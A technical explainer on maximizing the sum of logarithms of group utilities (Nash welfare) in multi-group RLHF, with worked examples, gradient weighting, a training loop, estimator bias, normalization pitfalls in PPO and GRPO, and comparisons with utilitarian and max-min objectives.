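# Optimizing the sum of log group utilities in multi-group RLHF

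## Groups, rewards and the sum of logarithms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Standard RLHF treats those judgements as if they all came from one person. In multi-group RLHF, the judgements come from several groups that want different things, but the developer still has to produce one model for all of them. The developer therefore needs a rule for trading off one group's satisfaction against another's. The most familiar rule is to maximize the sum of the groups' utilities. Another is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing their product and has been used in bargaining theory since 1950.

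### From preference pairs to a trained model

RLHF uses comparisons as its data. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which is usually easier than grading a single response on a numerical scale. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair.

A training algorithm needs a number to maximize, so developers next fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose:

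P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the comparisons cannot determine their overall level. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it matters much more when the objective includes a logarithm.

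The language model itself goes by the name of policy, written π(y | x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training raises the policy's expected reward by small steps along the policy gradient,

∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)],

where both averages run over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The right-hand side is a recipe. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the optimizer shifts the weights so as to raise the log-probability of that response in proportion to its score. (In practice the algorithm first subtracts a typical score, so that a response which does worse than usual becomes less likely.) Nobody can average over all possible responses. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, makes do with a random sample of them, as the RLHF Book, an online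 textbook, explains.

A reward model is an imperfect fit to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that trains hard against it will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in the present notation is

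maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

### One reward function per group

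Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use three responses to show what goes wrong when a developer pools everyone's comparisons. Half of the population ranks A over B over C, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. The other half has the reverse ranking, with rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1 for A, B and C. Each response wins half of its comparisons in the pooled data, so a single reward model cannot distinguish them, and the developer may end up with A or C by chance, which gives half of the population a reward of 0. B would give everyone 1/2, but the developer can identify this compromise only by recording which group made each comparison and fitting a separate reward function r_g for each group g.

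The utility of group g under a policy is then the expected reward that its own reward function assigns to the policy's responses:

U_g(π) = E[r_g(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π.

A single policy serves all the groups and has a separate utility for each. Any probability it gives to one group's favourite response is unavailable for another's. The problem differs from personalization, where the model is told which group it is addressing and answers accordingly. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a sum of logarithms in that setting, with the user's social group as an input to the model.

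The set-up requires somebody to decide which groups count and the developer to know which group each comparison came from. Zhong and colleagues take both as given, and so does most of what follows.

### The log-sum objective and its two basic properties

The log-sum objective is

maximize over π: Σ_g log(U_g(π) − d_g).

The disagreement point d_g is the baseline from which group g's gain is measured, for example the group's utility without training. The gain is U_g − d_g, and it must be positive for every group because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. The choice of d_g can change the optimal policy considerably. For now, we set d_g = 0 for every group, so that gain equals utility.

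The policy with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product of gains, because log a + log b = log(ab) and the logarithm is an increasing function. Dividing the sum by the number of groups gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the gains. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which studies agents that serve several users at once, calls this geometric mean Nash social welfare.

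If d_g = 0, multiplying all of one group's rewards by a positive constant c does not change the ranking of policies, because the group's term becomes log(cU_g) = log c + log U_g and log c is the same for every policy. The same holds for other disagreement points if d_g is also multiplied by c. Fan and colleagues point out that this scale invariance removes the need to tune the relative sizes of the rewards.

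RLHF gives a further reason to want it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a group's reward differences reflects how consistently its annotators choose. If 88% of one group and 73% of another prefer the same response in a pair, the fitted reward difference is about twice as large in the first group. A plain sum of rewards then gives the first group's preference about twice the weight, as if that group cared twice as much about the answer. That would be an odd conclusion to draw from how consistently its annotators choose.

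The other basic property is that trade-offs between groups depend on proportional changes in their gains. A 10% rise in one group's gain adds log 1.1 to the objective. To cancel it, another group's gain must shrink by the factor 1/1.1 = 10/11, a fall of about 9.1%, whether it started at 0.05 or at 5. A small absolute loss to a group with a small gain therefore weighs as much as a large absolute loss to a group with a large gain. The gradient of the objective multiplies each group's reward by one over that group's gain.

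### A worked example, with two rival objectives

The utilitarian objective is the sum or average of the groups' utilities. The max-min objective, which many authors call egalitarian, is the utility of the worst-off group. Both belong, with Nash welfare, to a family of averages computed by raising each utility to the power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. This gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p goes to minus infinity, only the smallest utility matters. In a two-user example from Fan and colleagues, the ordinary average ranks utilities of (10, 0) above (4, 4), but the geometric mean ranks (4, 4) higher because it is zero for (10, 0).

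A slightly less extreme example shows more clearly how the log-sum objective behaves. It has one prompt, two groups and three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. The numbers are illustrative, and neither they nor the calculations come from a published source.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Smaller of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
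| Always A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Reference (1/3 each) | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.933 | 0.433 | 0.217 |
| 21% A, 79% B | 0.583 | 0.4375 | 1.021 | 0.4375 | 0.255 |

The utilitarian choice is A, which has the largest sum. The max-min choice is B, because only C gives group 2 more than 0.5, and putting probability on C either makes group 1 worse off or requires a mixture with A that gives group 2 less than B does.

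The log-sum optimum is a mixture. Let a be the probability of A, and let B take the rest. Group 1 then has utility 0.9a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.4a, and group 2 has 0.2a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 − 0.3a. Their product is

(0.5 + 0.4a)(0.5 − 0.3a) = 0.25 + 0.05a − 0.12a².

Its derivative, 0.05 − 0.24a, is zero at a = 5/24, or about 0.21. At that point, the utilities are 0.583 and 0.4375. This is the optimum without a KL penalty, which would move the policy towards the uniform reference.

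This optimum gives C zero probability. An even mixture of A and C yields (0.5, 0.4), and B yields (0.5, 0.5), so if a policy uses both A and C, moving equal amounts of probability from each to B helps group 2 without hurting group 1. The only other policies that use C mix it with B. With probability c on C, the product is (0.5 − 0.4c)(0.5 + 0.1c) = 0.25 − 0.15c − 0.04c², which decreases as c rises from zero.

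The best choice in the example depends on whether policies can randomize. Zhong and colleagues analyze the Nash objective only for deterministic policies, which give one fixed response to each prompt. Under that restriction, the best choice would be B, the same as under max-min.

The example also shows why scale invariance matters. If group 2's rewards are ten times as large, A gives (0.9, 2), B gives (0.5, 5) and C gives (0.1, 6). Group 2 still ranks the responses in the same order, but the utilitarian choice changes from A to C. The max-min choice changes from B to A, because group 1 is now worse off under every response. The log-sum optimum stays at 21% A and 79% B.

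The utilitarian side still has a serious argument. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases the additive objective in RLHF on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each individual's preferences over risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences obey them too and treat individuals alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities.

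The log-sum objective has to break one of these conditions, and in the example it breaks the requirement that the social ranking maximize expected utility. It ranks the mixture of A and B above both A for sure and B for sure, whereas no expected-utility maximizer ranks a lottery above every one of its prizes. A defender can answer that a lottery may be fairer than any of its prizes because it divides the chances between the groups, and that Harsanyi's sum needs utilities on a common scale, which preference pairs do not supply. Neither answer refutes the theorem, but the lack of a common scale is hard to avoid in RLHF.

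### Bargaining and network traffic

The product of gains comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He set both utilities to zero at the outcome of no cooperation, after which each utility can only be rescaled by a positive number. He also allowed agreements to use a lottery, much as a language model samples its responses, so any mixture of two available outcomes is also available.

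Nash then imposed three conditions on the solution. No other available outcome may be better for both people. If the situation is symmetric, both get the same. And if the solution for a set of outcomes lies in a subset of that set, it must also be the solution for that subset.

These conditions imply that the solution is the outcome with the largest product of utilities. We can rescale the utilities so that this outcome is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because otherwise some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set of available outcomes therefore fits in a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1), so by the third condition (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

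Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a higher sum (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56).

This argument carries over only partly to training a model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a bargaining problem as multi-objective optimization with a reference point, and mathematically the fit is close. But Nash was describing what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree to when each can refuse. The groups in RLHF don't negotiate and can't veto the outcome, since a developer chooses for them. The argument from Nash's conditions still applies if they are taken as requirements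 of fairness, and it is as strong as one finds the third condition.

This literature also uses Nash's name for a different idea. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparison, and does not multiply utilities. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two ideas and classifies welfare and bargaining objectives as "non-game" methods.

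Engineers arrived at the same objective while studying network traffic. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) studied generalizations of a scheme in which a sender raises its transmission rate step by step and cuts it by a fraction when the network is congested. They proved that two classes of such algorithms are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. An allocation is proportionally fair if the percentage changes from moving to any other feasible allocation sum to zero or less. When mixtures are available, this is the same as maximizing the sum of logarithms.

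The mixture of 21% A and 79% B passes the test. Switching from it to A alone would raise group 1's utility by 54.3% and lower group 2's by the same percentage. Switching to B alone would lower group 1's utility by 14.3% and raise group 2's by the same percentage. Switching to C would lower group 1's utility by 82.9% and raise group 2's by only 37.1%.

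## How the gradient weights each group

Gradient ascent on the log-sum objective needs its gradient, and the chain rule gives it in one line. The derivative of log z is 1/z and d_g is a constant, so

∇ Σ_g log(U_g − d_g) = Σ_g ∇U_g / (U_g − d_g) = Σ_g w_g ∇U_g.

The factor w_g = 1/(U_g − d_g) is the group weight. Each ∇U_g is an ordinary policy gradient, the average of r_g(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over sampled responses. A group's weight is the same for every response, so it can go inside that average:

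Σ_g w_g ∇U_g = E[(Σ_g w_g r_g(x, y)) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is the policy gradient for the combined reward Σ_g w_g r_g, so one step on the log-sum objective is an ordinary RLHF step on that reward with the weights held fixed. A developer with a working RLHF system needs to change only the reward. The disagreement point affects the gradient only through the weights. Subtracting d_g from every reward in group g would have no further effect, because the policy gradient of a constant reward is zero.

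The same rule holds for any differentiable function of several average rewards. The weight on each reward is the function's derivative with respect to that reward's average. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019) derived this gradient in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, where they wanted to share a cellular base station fairly among its users. For a plain sum, the derivatives are all 1, so the weights never change. Weights of 1/U_g^α give α-fairness, which ranks policies the same way as the power averages with p = 1 − α. The log-sum objective is the case α = 1, and higher values of α put relatively more weight on the worst-off group.

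### The weights in the running example

In the example with responses A, B and C, the uniform reference policy gives the groups utilities of 0.5 and 0.433. With d_g = 0, the first weights are 1/0.5 = 2.0 and 1/0.433 = 2.31. The combined reward of A is then 2.0 × 0.9 + 2.31 × 0.2 = 2.26. (As before, the calculations for this example do not come from a published source.)

B scores 2.15 and C scores 1.58. The average score under the policy is 2, the number of groups, because w_g U_g = 1 for each group. The first step therefore makes A and B more likely and C less likely. It raises A the most, even though the optimum gives A only 21% probability.

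The weights correct this as training goes on. As a simple stand-in for a gradient step, suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by e raised to its combined reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. One update gives 42% A, 37% B and 21% C. Group 1's utility is now 0.582 and group 2's has fallen to 0.396, so the weights become 1.72 and 2.52, and B's combined reward overtakes A's.

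| Response | Combined reward at the uniform policy (weights 2.00 and 2.31) | After one update (1.72 and 2.52) | At the optimum (1.71 and 2.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.26 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| B | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| C | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.54 |

Compared with B, A gives 0.4 more utility to group 1 and 0.3 less to group 2, so A scores higher exactly when w₁/w₂ exceeds 0.75. This ratio is 0.87 at the uniform policy and 0.75 at the optimum. A and B therefore score equally at the optimum, and a small shift of probability between them leaves the objective unchanged to first order, while any shift to C lowers it.

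The developer has to keep recomputing the weights during training. Training to convergence with the initial weights would produce a policy that always gives A, the response with the highest combined reward under those weights. The predicted change in the objective with fixed weights is 2.0 × 0.4 − 2.31 × 0.233 = +0.26, but the objective actually falls by 0.19. Fixing the weights at their optimum values would not work either, because A and B would then tie. Every mixture of the two would have the same combined reward, so nothing would hold the policy at 21%.

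The group weights go out of date as the policy changes. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) studied α-fair objectives in games with several learning agents. They proved that the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted with fixed weights, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies. This supports the usual practice of keeping each update small. They tested practical versions of the method with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two games where agents harvest apples from a shared supply. Higher values of α mostly gave more equal outcomes, but performance often degraded above 1, where the agents with the lowest returns dominated the gradient. A tighter limit on each update helped only partly. These games are very different from language models, but it is mildly encouraging that the problems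 began above α = 1, the value that corresponds to the logarithm.

### The training loop

With several reward models in place, the whole procedure is short:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses from the current policy.
2. Score every response with every group's reward model.
3. Average each group's scores over the batch to get an estimate Û_g of its utility.
4. Set w_g = 1/(Û_g − d_g).
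5. Give each response the combined reward Σ_g w_g r_g and update the policy, treating the weights as constants.
6. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Agarwal and Aggarwal's algorithm has the same structure. It collects a set of trajectories, evaluates the derivatives at the sample averages, takes a step and repeats. Compared with single-reward RLHF, optimizing the sum of log group utilities requires one more reward-model pass per response for each additional group, but the same number of policy updates per batch.

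Step 3 must come before step 4, because taking the logarithm of each response's reward and then averaging would optimize a different objective. Step 4 also assumes that every group's gain is well above zero, because the weight grows without bound as the gain approaches zero and is negative below it.

### What a sample does to the weights

Step 4 divides by an estimate. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a central controller that acts for several agents, and gave the estimator for the sum of logarithms, which they call proportional fairness. For n sampled responses y₁ to y_n, and with d_g = 0, it reads

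ĝ = Σ_g [Σ_i r_g(y_i) ∇ log π(y_i)] / [Σ_i r_g(y_i)].

The numerator estimates ∇U_g and the denominator estimates U_g, each up to a factor of n that cancels. Ju and colleagues call this estimator unbiased, but a footnote in their appendix explains that they mean it approaches the true gradient as the number of samples goes to infinity. Statisticians call this property consistency, and the estimator has it. The estimator is not unbiased in the usual sense, which requires the estimates to average out to the true value at any sample size.

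When the gradient is estimated from a single sample (n = 1), the reward in the numerator cancels the reward in the denominator, so every group contributes ∇ log π(y₁) regardless of how it rated the response. The expected value of ∇ log π is zero, so the average policy update is also zero.

With larger samples the bias shrinks but does not vanish. Part of it comes from the reciprocal. Expanding 1/Û around the true utility U and averaging gives

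E[1/Û] ≈ (1/U) · (1 + σ²/(nU²)),

where σ² is the variance of the group's reward across responses. The weight is too large on average, by an amount of order 1/n, and the error is greatest for groups whose rewards vary a lot relative to their mean. At the uniform policy in the running example, eight samples inflate group 1's weight by 5.3% and group 2's by 1.9%. The rest of the bias arises because the same responses appear in the numerator and the denominator. A batch that happens to contain many responses that group 1 likes has a large estimated gradient for group 1 and, at the same time, a small estimated weight.

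Together, the two effects can move the point where training settles. For a policy that uses only A and B, with two samples per update, the average step moves probability towards B at every mixture, so the policy would end up always choosing B. With 20 samples, it would settle at about 18% A, when the correct share is 21%.

Ju and colleagues used 20 trajectories per update in a simulation with two agents, two states, two actions and three time steps. The policy was a small neural network. Averaged over ten seeds, the method came close to the optimal value within 1,000 iterations. This result is compatible with a small bias, especially since the rewards lay between 0.15 and 0.95 and never came near zero.

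The bias is rarely the main concern in language-model training. A utility is an average over all prompts, so the whole batch can be used to estimate it. With 100 responses at the uniform policy, the bias in group 1's weight is about 0.4%, while the typical random error is about 6.5%, because random error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. To remove the second part of the bias, a developer can estimate the weights from responses that aren't used in the gradient.

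### Running averages and their lag

The usual cure for a noisy estimate is to average over several batches. An exponential running average updates each group's estimate by

h_g ← λ h_g + (1 − λ) Û_g,

with λ between 0 and 1, and the weight becomes 1/(h_g − d_g). If the batches are independent and the policy is changing slowly, the variance falls by the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.8 that is one ninth, as if the batch were nine times as large. The 6.5% error above would drop to about 2.2%.

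The drawback is that the running average lags behind the current policy. If a group's utility changes by the same amount at every update, the average with λ = 0.8 trails it by four updates' worth of change. After a sudden change, about half of the gap remains after three updates and a tenth after ten. When a group's utility is falling, the average is too high and the weight too low, so the group gets less protection than it should under the objective. When a group's utility is rising, its weight stays too large for a while, and the policy can overshoot and swing back.

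Slow policy updates reduce the problem because the policy moves less within the effective averaging window. The average should also start from a measured utility. If it starts at zero, with λ = 0.8 and d_g = 0, the first update gives h_g = 0.2 Û_g, which makes every group's first weight five times too large.

### Normalization in PPO and GRPO

The derivation so far assumed that the optimizer uses the combined reward unchanged, but most RLHF code rescales it first. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) both subtract a baseline from the rewards to get advantages, and both commonly divide the advantages by their standard deviation. PPO implementations usually do this across the batch, while GRPO does it separately for each prompt, using several responses sampled for that prompt. The "group" in GRPO's name is this set of responses, not a group of people.

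If the developer combines the rewards before normalizing, doubling both weights doubles the combined advantage and its standard deviation, so the normalized advantage stays the same. Only the ratio of the weights affects it. Losing the overall scale of the weights does not move the optimum under PPO's batch-wide division, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its direction.

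The overall size of the step does change, though. Close to the optimum, the combined rewards of A and B are nearly equal, so the true gradient is small. Dividing by their standard deviation scales the remaining difference up to the usual size, so the policy keeps oscillating around 21% unless the learning rate shrinks. Because GRPO divides separately for each prompt, it also gives extra influence to prompts on which the combined reward varies little. This can shift the compromise the policy reaches, because a neural network shares its parameters across prompts and can't treat each one separately.

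Normalizing each group's rewards before combining them is more harmful because it divides group g's reward by its own standard deviation σ_g, which changes the group's effective weight from w_g to w_g/σ_g. At the uniform policy in the running example, σ₁ is 0.327 and σ₂ is 0.170, so the effective weights are 6.1 and 13.6. The combined rewards become 8.2 for A, 9.9 for B and 8.8 for C, so A goes from the best response to the worst.

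Dividing by σ₁ and σ₂ also moves the stationary point. In any mixture of A and B, σ₁ is proportional to 0.4 and σ₂ to 0.3, the sizes of the two groups' reward differences, so the division cancels those differences. A and B then score equally only if w₁ = w₂, which requires equal utilities, and the utilities are equal only when the policy always chooses B. A developer trying to maximize the sum of logarithms would get the max-min choice instead, and no error message would appear.

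This order also breaks scale invariance. The weight 1/U_g already cancels the scale of a group's rewards, and dividing by σ_g cancels it a second time. If group 2's rewards are ten times as large, its influence on the combined reward falls to a tenth, and training in the example ends with the policy always choosing A instead of always choosing B. The safe order is to compute the utilities and weights from the raw rewards, combine the weighted rewards, and then normalize. Computing the utilities from normalized rewards does not work, because normalization sets their mean to zero.

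PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and serve as the baseline. If the critic predicts the combined reward, its target changes whenever the group weights change. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training one critic per agent and applying the weights only when they sum the advantages. The equivalent in multi-group RLHF would be one critic, or one output of a shared critic, for each group.

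### A reversed softmax in place of the reciprocal

A rule can favour worse-off groups without being the gradient of a sum of logarithms. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, work in a federated setting, where each group keeps its preference data to itself. A server samples responses from the policy, each group scores them locally, and the server receives only the scores. It keeps a running average h_g of each group's rewards with λ = 0.8, and computes weights with a reversed softmax:

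α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/T), with T = 0.1.

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups, so the weights add up to 1. A group with a lower average gets a higher weight, as under the log-sum objective, but the ratio of two groups' weights depends on the difference between their averages. A gap of 0.1 always gives the worse-off group 2.7 times the weight of the other. Under the log-sum objective, weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the utilities, so the same gap gives a ratio of 3 for utilities of 0.05 and 0.15 but only 1.13 for 0.75 and 0.85. The softmax weights also stay finite when a utility reaches zero, but they depend on the scale of the rewards, and T needs tuning.

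These weights are the gradient of the objective −T log Σ_g exp(−U_g/T), a smooth approximation to the smallest utility. The rule therefore leans towards max-min, and more strongly as T shrinks. In the running example, training with the softmax weights at T = 0.1 would settle at about 4% A, compared with 21% for the log-sum objective and none for max-min. The derivation and the 4% figure are not in the paper.

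For each response, Srewa and colleagues average exp(α_g r_g) over the groups and take the logarithm, rather than simply adding up the weighted rewards. This tilts the result slightly towards groups that like the response. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, with a fairness index of at least 0.99, the method switches to a plain average. They then normalize the resulting rewards in each batch and train on them with PPO.

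They tested the method on survey questions. One dataset treats countries as groups and the other uses demographic groups in the United States. The model had to predict either the distribution of a group's answers or the ranking of the options, and its reward was its closeness to each group's answers. The comparison covered three small models and two other ways to combine the rewards, the plain average and the minimum. For the distribution task with countries, the final scores were as follows (average over groups / worst-off group, on a scale from 0 to 1):

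| Model | Plain average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

On the country data, APPA has the best scores in every row. The paper's headline figure, a 28% improvement for the worst-off group over plain averaging, comes from the ranking task, where Gemma's lowest score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. On the demographic data, the minimum rule sometimes did better than APPA. It gave Qwen a higher average on the distribution task (0.823 against 0.780), and on the ranking task it gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score with both Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230).

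The results warrant caution even where APPA wins. The tables give one number per configuration and no error bars. With Gemma and Llama, the minimum rule left the worst-off country no better off than plain averaging did, which is strange for a rule designed to help it and may reflect noise or poor optimization. It is also odd that, in eight of nine comparisons on the distribution task with countries, the reported fairness index is 0.030 lower for averaging than for the minimum rule, to three decimal places. The paper does not explain why. Finally, the groups' answers are predictions from a separate model, which supplies both the training reward and the standard for evaluation.

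The experiment also changes the weights, the way they combine the rewards, and the switch to a plain average all at once. It gives some evidence that weighting groups by their reward history can beat both fixed equal weights and using only the minimum. It does not show whether a softmax is better than a reciprocal. Replacing the softmax with 1/h_g and summing the weighted rewards directly would test the log-sum objective in the same pipeline, but Srewa and colleagues did not run that comparison.

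## Logarithm of the average or average of the logarithm

Papers use the name Nash welfare both for the logarithm of an average and for the average of the logarithms. With d_g = 0, the logarithm can go in three places:

- **Overall:** Σ_g log E_x E_y[r_g(x, y)]
- **Per-prompt:** E_x[Σ_g log E_y[r_g(x, y)]]
- **Per-response:** E_x E_y[Σ_g log r_g(x, y)]

The overall objective is the log-sum objective from the previous sections, with one logarithm per group. The per-prompt objective takes the logarithm of a group's average reward on each prompt, then averages over prompts. The per-response objective takes the logarithm of each individual score.

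Jensen's inequality puts them in order. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. Applying this to the responses, and then to the prompts, gives

per-response ≤ per-prompt ≤ overall

for every policy. The values coincide only if each group's reward does not vary. The inequality orders the values that one policy gets under the three objectives, but the objectives can still disagree about which policy is best.

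### What each objective selects

The running example has a single prompt, so the overall and per-prompt objectives are the same, and both select 21% A and 79% B. The per-response objective gives each response a fixed score, the logarithm of the product of its rewards. The products are 0.18 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.06 for C, so the scores are −1.71, −1.39 and −2.81. A policy's value is the average of these scores, which cannot exceed the largest one, so the best policy always chooses B.

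A second example, again with numbers invented for illustration, separates all three. Two prompts are equally common. On the first, the policy can give a partisan response worth 1 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2, or a neutral response worth 0.5 to each. The second prompt is the same with the groups swapped.

| Objective | Partisan responses at the optimum | Utility of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 100% | 0.60 |
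| Per-prompt | 33% | 0.53 |
| Per-response | 0% | 0.50 |

Under the overall objective, each group gets the response it prefers on the prompt where it has more at stake, and both have an average utility of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Under the per-prompt objective, the groups compromise within each prompt. If a is the share of partisan responses, the product of the groups' expected utilities on either prompt is (0.5 + 0.5a)(0.5 − 0.3a), which peaks at a = 1/3. Under the per-response objective, the neutral response is always chosen, because its product of utilities is 0.25 and the partisan response's is 0.2.

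Both groups are better off on average under the overall objective. This objective rises with every group's utility, so no other available policy can be better for every group than the one that maximizes it. The other two objectives don't guarantee this. But under the overall objective, group 2 gets only 0.2 every time someone asks the first prompt.

### Is a coin flip a fair compromise?

The two objectives differ most when there are only two responses, one giving the groups utilities of (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The best policy under the overall objective chooses each response with probability 0.5, which gives each group an expected utility of 0.5. The per-response objective is minus infinity for every policy, because each response gives one group zero utility, so it cannot be used to rank policies.

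Fan and colleagues use a similar case to argue against the overall objective. They add a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The geometric mean of the expected rewards is 0.5 for the coin flip, slightly higher than for the steady policy. If one instead takes the geometric mean of each outcome and then averages, the coin flip scores 0 and the steady policy scores almost 0.5. Fan and colleagues prefer the second calculation because they do not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and evens out only across episodes.

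The objection is that both users expect more from the coin flip, so choosing the steady policy overrules a preference they share. Each objective violates a different condition of Harsanyi's theorem. The overall objective violates the condition that the social ranking maximize expected utility, as the running example showed. The per-response objective satisfies that condition because it averages a fixed score, but it violates the condition that society be indifferent whenever every individual is. Each user values a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same as a certain (0.5, 0.5), but the per-response objective scores the two very differently.

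The right objective depends on who is affected by each response. If members of each group ask many questions and read their own answers, the overall objective fits better because it measures how well the model serves them over time. If everyone gets the same response, such as a single public statement, the per-response objective is easier to defend. The same is true when the r_g represent standards that each response should meet instead of groups of people. For example, a model that alternates between useful but dangerous answers and safe but useless ones has respectable averages for helpfulness and safety without ever giving a good answer.

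The per-prompt objective suits cases where different people ask different prompts. In the two-prompt example, a member of group 2 who only asks the first prompt gets 0.2 each time under the overall objective, and doesn't benefit from other members doing well on the second. However, the per-prompt objective requires the developer to estimate each group's average reward on each prompt, which takes several sampled responses per prompt. A developer who samples one response and uses the logarithm of its score as the reward is optimizing the per-response objective instead.

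### Why expected Nash welfare can be intractable

Fan and colleagues also prove that the objective they prefer is hard to optimize. In their setting, an agent takes a series of actions that each add to the users' rewards, and the objective is the expected geometric mean of the users' total rewards.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing m indivisible items among n users to maximize the product of their utilities. In the corresponding reinforcement learning task, the agent goes through the items one by one and decides who gets each, so an episode produces a complete division. A policy with nearly maximal expected welfare would therefore yield a nearly optimal division. But for some constant factor, finding a division within that factor of the best is NP-hard, so finding such a policy is NP-hard too. This holds even though the task is deterministic and has only one state per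 item and one action per user. Tabular tasks like this one, where every state and action can be listed, are usually the easy case in reinforcement learning.

The best action can also depend on the rewards users have already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two users. If their totals are 10 and 2, the next unit of reward should go to the second user, but if the totals are 2 and 10, it should go to the first. A policy based only on the current state cannot distinguish these cases. In an example with n users, Fan and colleagues show that such a policy achieves an expected welfare of at most 1/n, while one that takes past rewards into account achieves 1.

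They respond with a version of Q-learning that stores a vector of expected future rewards for each state and action. The agent adds this vector to the rewards received so far and takes the action whose total gives the highest welfare. They prove that the stored values converge, though not that the resulting policy is optimal. In two simulated grid worlds, the algorithm reached higher average Nash welfare than the best fixed weighting of the rewards.

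The overall objective avoids this difficulty. Fan and colleagues cite Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan for the fact that an efficient method exists. The reason is easiest to see with one prompt, where

U_g = Σ_y π(y) r_g(y).

Each group's utility is linear in the response probabilities. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, a sum of concave functions is concave, and any mixture of two policies is also a policy. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum.

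With several steps, the probability of a path is a product of action probabilities, so expected returns are no longer linear in the policy. A change of variables restores linearity. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ if the rewards are. In these variables

U_g = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_g(s, a),

and the only constraints, besides μ ≥ 0, are that the flow into each state equals the flow out:

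Σ_a μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the transition probabilities. Both the utilities and the constraints are linear in μ, so maximizing Σ_g log U_g is again a concave problem. Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over actions gives a policy. In the item problem, the probability of giving an item to a user now works like a share of the item, and dividing goods into shares is much easier than allocating them whole.

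The occupancy measure μ does not determine the expected logarithm of a total, because two policies can have the same μ even though one gives everything to a single user in each episode and the other splits every episode evenly.

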